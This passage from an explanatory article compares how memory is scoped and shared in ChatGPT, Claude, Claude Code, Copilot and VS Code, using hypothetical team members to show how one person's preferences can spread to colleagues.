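Members can also branch a colleague's chat, continuing it separately from the original. If Dana branches one of Omar's chats, the conversation begins with his requests and continues with hers. The model would have to work out that "I" refers first to Omar and then to Dana, which is the role-grounding problem that Bu and colleagues found in forwarded chats.

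Project members can't see a list of what ChatGPT remembers from the project. To stop ChatGPT from using a chat, someone has to delete that chat or, where the settings allow, move it elsewhere. Members can delete the chats they own, so Dana may not be able to remove Omar's. If she has edit access, she could add a project instruction asking for full paragraphs, but it would apply to the whole team.

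OpenAI separated personal and shared memory more strictly in group chats, where several people talked to ChatGPT in one conversation. According to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or create new memories from them. Each group could have its own custom instructions. One participant's taste could still influence the answers within the conversation, but ChatGPT didn't carry it into other conversations.

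Some users found this too strict. A forum post titled *Feature Request* complained that ChatGPT treated the creator of a group chat like a stranger, and proposed loading only the creator's memory to avoid mixing identities. But that would bring one person's preferences into answers meant for everybody. For example, if the creator is vegetarian, the group may see only vegetarian restaurants.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026. OpenAI describes this as simplifying the product and doesn't mention memory as a reason.

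### Claude: memory for projects and for Slack channels

Anthropic's assistant Claude also has personal memory, but its projects are less isolated by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude uses a project's memory together with the person's memory from chats outside projects. It saves new entries to the project but can also use them in chats outside it, so a format that one client insists on could turn up in Dana's private letters. *How can I create and manage projects?* explains that turning off the "Use account memory" switch keeps a project fully separate.

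In a shared project, members with edit rights can change the instructions and reference files, which affect everyone. Anthropic's *Manage project visibility and sharing* explains that members' chats stay private unless they share them. It is unclear from these articles whether members also share the memory that Claude builds up in the project. For Dana, this matters more than who can see the chats, since a preference that Claude extracted from a chat with Omar could affect her work even if she never sees the chat.

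Anthropic gives employers less access to personal memory than GitHub does, because owners of a company Claude account can't view or edit individual members' entries. By default, Claude also doesn't save sensitive topics such as health. On a shared login, this should reduce the risk that Ines learns of Paul's diagnosis from a dinner suggestion.

Claude Tag works inside a team's Slack channels. Anthropic states that Claude organises its notes by channel rather than by person. Anyone in a channel can add, read or correct its notes by talking to Claude there. From public channels, Claude can also save notes for the whole workspace, and it reads these notes in every channel, including private ones.

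Shared channel notes suit team conventions. If Lena's team agrees on tables, she can tell Claude to remember that reports in this channel go out as tables, and the note will correctly apply to Tomas. But if she is only expressing her own taste, he will get tables too, because the notes have no separate place for each person's preferences. Claude keeps separate notes for one-to-one direct messages, where a personal preference would be safer.

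Claude also saves notes without being asked, such as decisions the channel has made, so it has to judge whether a remark was a decision. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, when someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, it receives up to 50 messages from the thread's start, so it can miss the latest ones in a long thread. For example, it could read Lena's early request for tables but not the later message in which the team settled on prose. Anthropic advises restating anything critical when mentioning Claude.

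Anthropic warns that old notes can describe owners or conventions that no longer exist, and suggests reviewing them weekly. The review would work best if someone in the channel remembers why a note is there, since the notes aren't organised by person.

### Memory files for coding agents

Coding agents can also keep their memory in ordinary text files, which people can open and edit. In Claude Code, where a file is stored determines whom it affects. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four places for files of instructions, all named CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md:

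- one that an organisation installs on its machines, for all its users;
- one in a user's home folder, for that person's work on every project;
- one in the repository, which colleagues receive through version control;
- one in the project folder that version control should ignore, for one person's wishes about that project.

Claude Code reads all of these files, the organisation's first and the personal project file last, but Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between rules that contradict each other. If Dana's own file asks for commas and the repository's file requires semicolons, she can't be sure that Claude will use the semicolons the accounting program needs.

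Claude also writes its own notes, called auto memory, based on a person's corrections and preferences. These stay on one machine, with a separate folder for each repository. If Omar asks Claude Code to always use a certain tool, Claude saves the request there by default. To make it a team rule, he has to ask Claude to add it to CLAUDE.md or edit that file himself. This default keeps most of Omar's personal habits from reaching Dana, but it may also keep a real convention from reaching her.

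The repository's CLAUDE.md file is shared, so anyone who commits a line to it writes a rule for everybody. Git records a name for each change, but that record has the same weaknesses as `git blame`. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as something people write, but Claude can draft one with the `/init` command, which looks for conventions in the existing code. In Dana's repository, that could turn the clipped names and the row limit into written instructions, committed under her name. An optional version of the command asks follow-up questions and shows a proposal before it writes anything, so she could object first.

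A team might record the reason for a rule in its CLAUDE.md file, for example "limit set because of the mail server". If the reason is in a block-level HTML comment, Claude Code removes it before giving the text to the model. Anthropic intends these comments as notes for human maintainers, and removing them saves space in the model's context. But the model then sees the rule without the detail that would suggest asking whether it still applies.

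VS Code has a similar system of local files for a person, a repository and a single session, but in February 2027 it will remove the mode that uses them. It has also added an experimental option to store Copilot's repository memories in a file inside the repository, where colleagues could review changes before merging them. The agent can include this file in its own commits, so a memory might get into the shared code without anyone having read it.

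### Voice profiles

Amazon's Alexa and Google's speakers offer voice profiles, which compare the voice of the person talking with samples that household members have recorded. Igor suggested similar profiles for ChatGPT that would switch when the system recognises a voice.

Identifying people by voice would help those who forget to switch profiles, but the system would be guessing who is speaking. If it mistakes Ines for Paul, it may apply his preferences to her request and also save her request as evidence about him. The same can happen with a visitor who has no profile, unless the system has a category for unknown voices. An assistant could use a likely match to choose music, but it should ask who is speaking before making a purchase or answering a question about medicine.

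### How the designs compare

| Memory | Unit of memory | Is the author recorded? | Is the scope stated? | Who can correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot repository facts | One repository | Citations point to code, not to a person | Yes, in the prompt before saving | Contributors can ask for a replacement; administrators can delete |
| Copilot user preferences | One user, separately for each paying organisation | Yes, and citations may quote the user | Yes, in the same prompt | The user; company administrators can delete |
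| ChatGPT memory | One account | The account, and sometimes a link to the chat | Fixed by the account | Anyone using the login |
| ChatGPT shared projects | One project | An icon shows who created each chat | Fixed when someone shares the project | Members delete their own chats; editors change instructions and files |
| Claude's personal memory | One account, with separate memory for each project | The account | Partly, through a switch for each project | The user, but not the company's owners |
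| Claude in Slack | A channel or the whole workspace | Notes aren't organised by person | If the person asking names it | Anyone in the channel; an organisation owner |
| Claude Code's shared CLAUDE.md | One repository | Only through the version history | Yes, by the file's location | Anyone who can change the repository |
| Claude Code's auto memory | One repository on one machine | Claude writes it for whoever uses the machine | Yes, by the folder's location | Anyone who can open the folder |

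Most of these designs record which place or account an entry belongs to. Copilot's user preferences come closest to recording who held a preference, because they can include the person's own words.

### Separate memories or a common one

Access rules keep separate memories apart, so the separation doesn't depend on a model following labels, which it sometimes failed to do in Hu and colleagues' tests. Separate memories also protect privacy and let people correct what an assistant has stored about them without affecting anyone else.

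When memory is only personal, each team member has to spend time teaching the assistant the same conventions. The forum post *Enable Memory Persistence Within Projects in ChatGPT Teams* described reloading summaries into every conversation as slow and inconsistent, and asked for a project memory that would apply agreed style decisions. OpenAI's shared projects now provide some of this. GitHub similarly argues that Copilot's repository facts save developers from repeatedly explaining the same conventions.

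Shared memory is also easier to correct. Suppose 20 people use an assistant that has stored an outdated build command, and each has a 10 percent chance of fixing the entry in a given month. With shared memory, there is an 88 percent chance that somebody fixes it for everyone that month. With separate memories, about two people would fix their own copies and 18 would still have the wrong command. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people don't leave the job to each other, as members of shared streaming accounts often did.

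The argument works for build commands because a wrong one fails visibly, but a personal preference in shared memory doesn't look like a mistake. Dana may dislike Omar's abbreviated names and still assume the team agreed on them, so she won't correct the entry however often she sees it.

It therefore makes sense to share facts that people can check and conventions the team has agreed on, and to keep everything else personal until somebody asks. VS Code recommends a process for sharing notes from its local memory files. A developer checks a useful note against the code, moves it into the project's documentation, has colleagues review the change and then removes the local copy. The row limit would pass the check against the code, but Mei could mention during the review that the mail server is gone.
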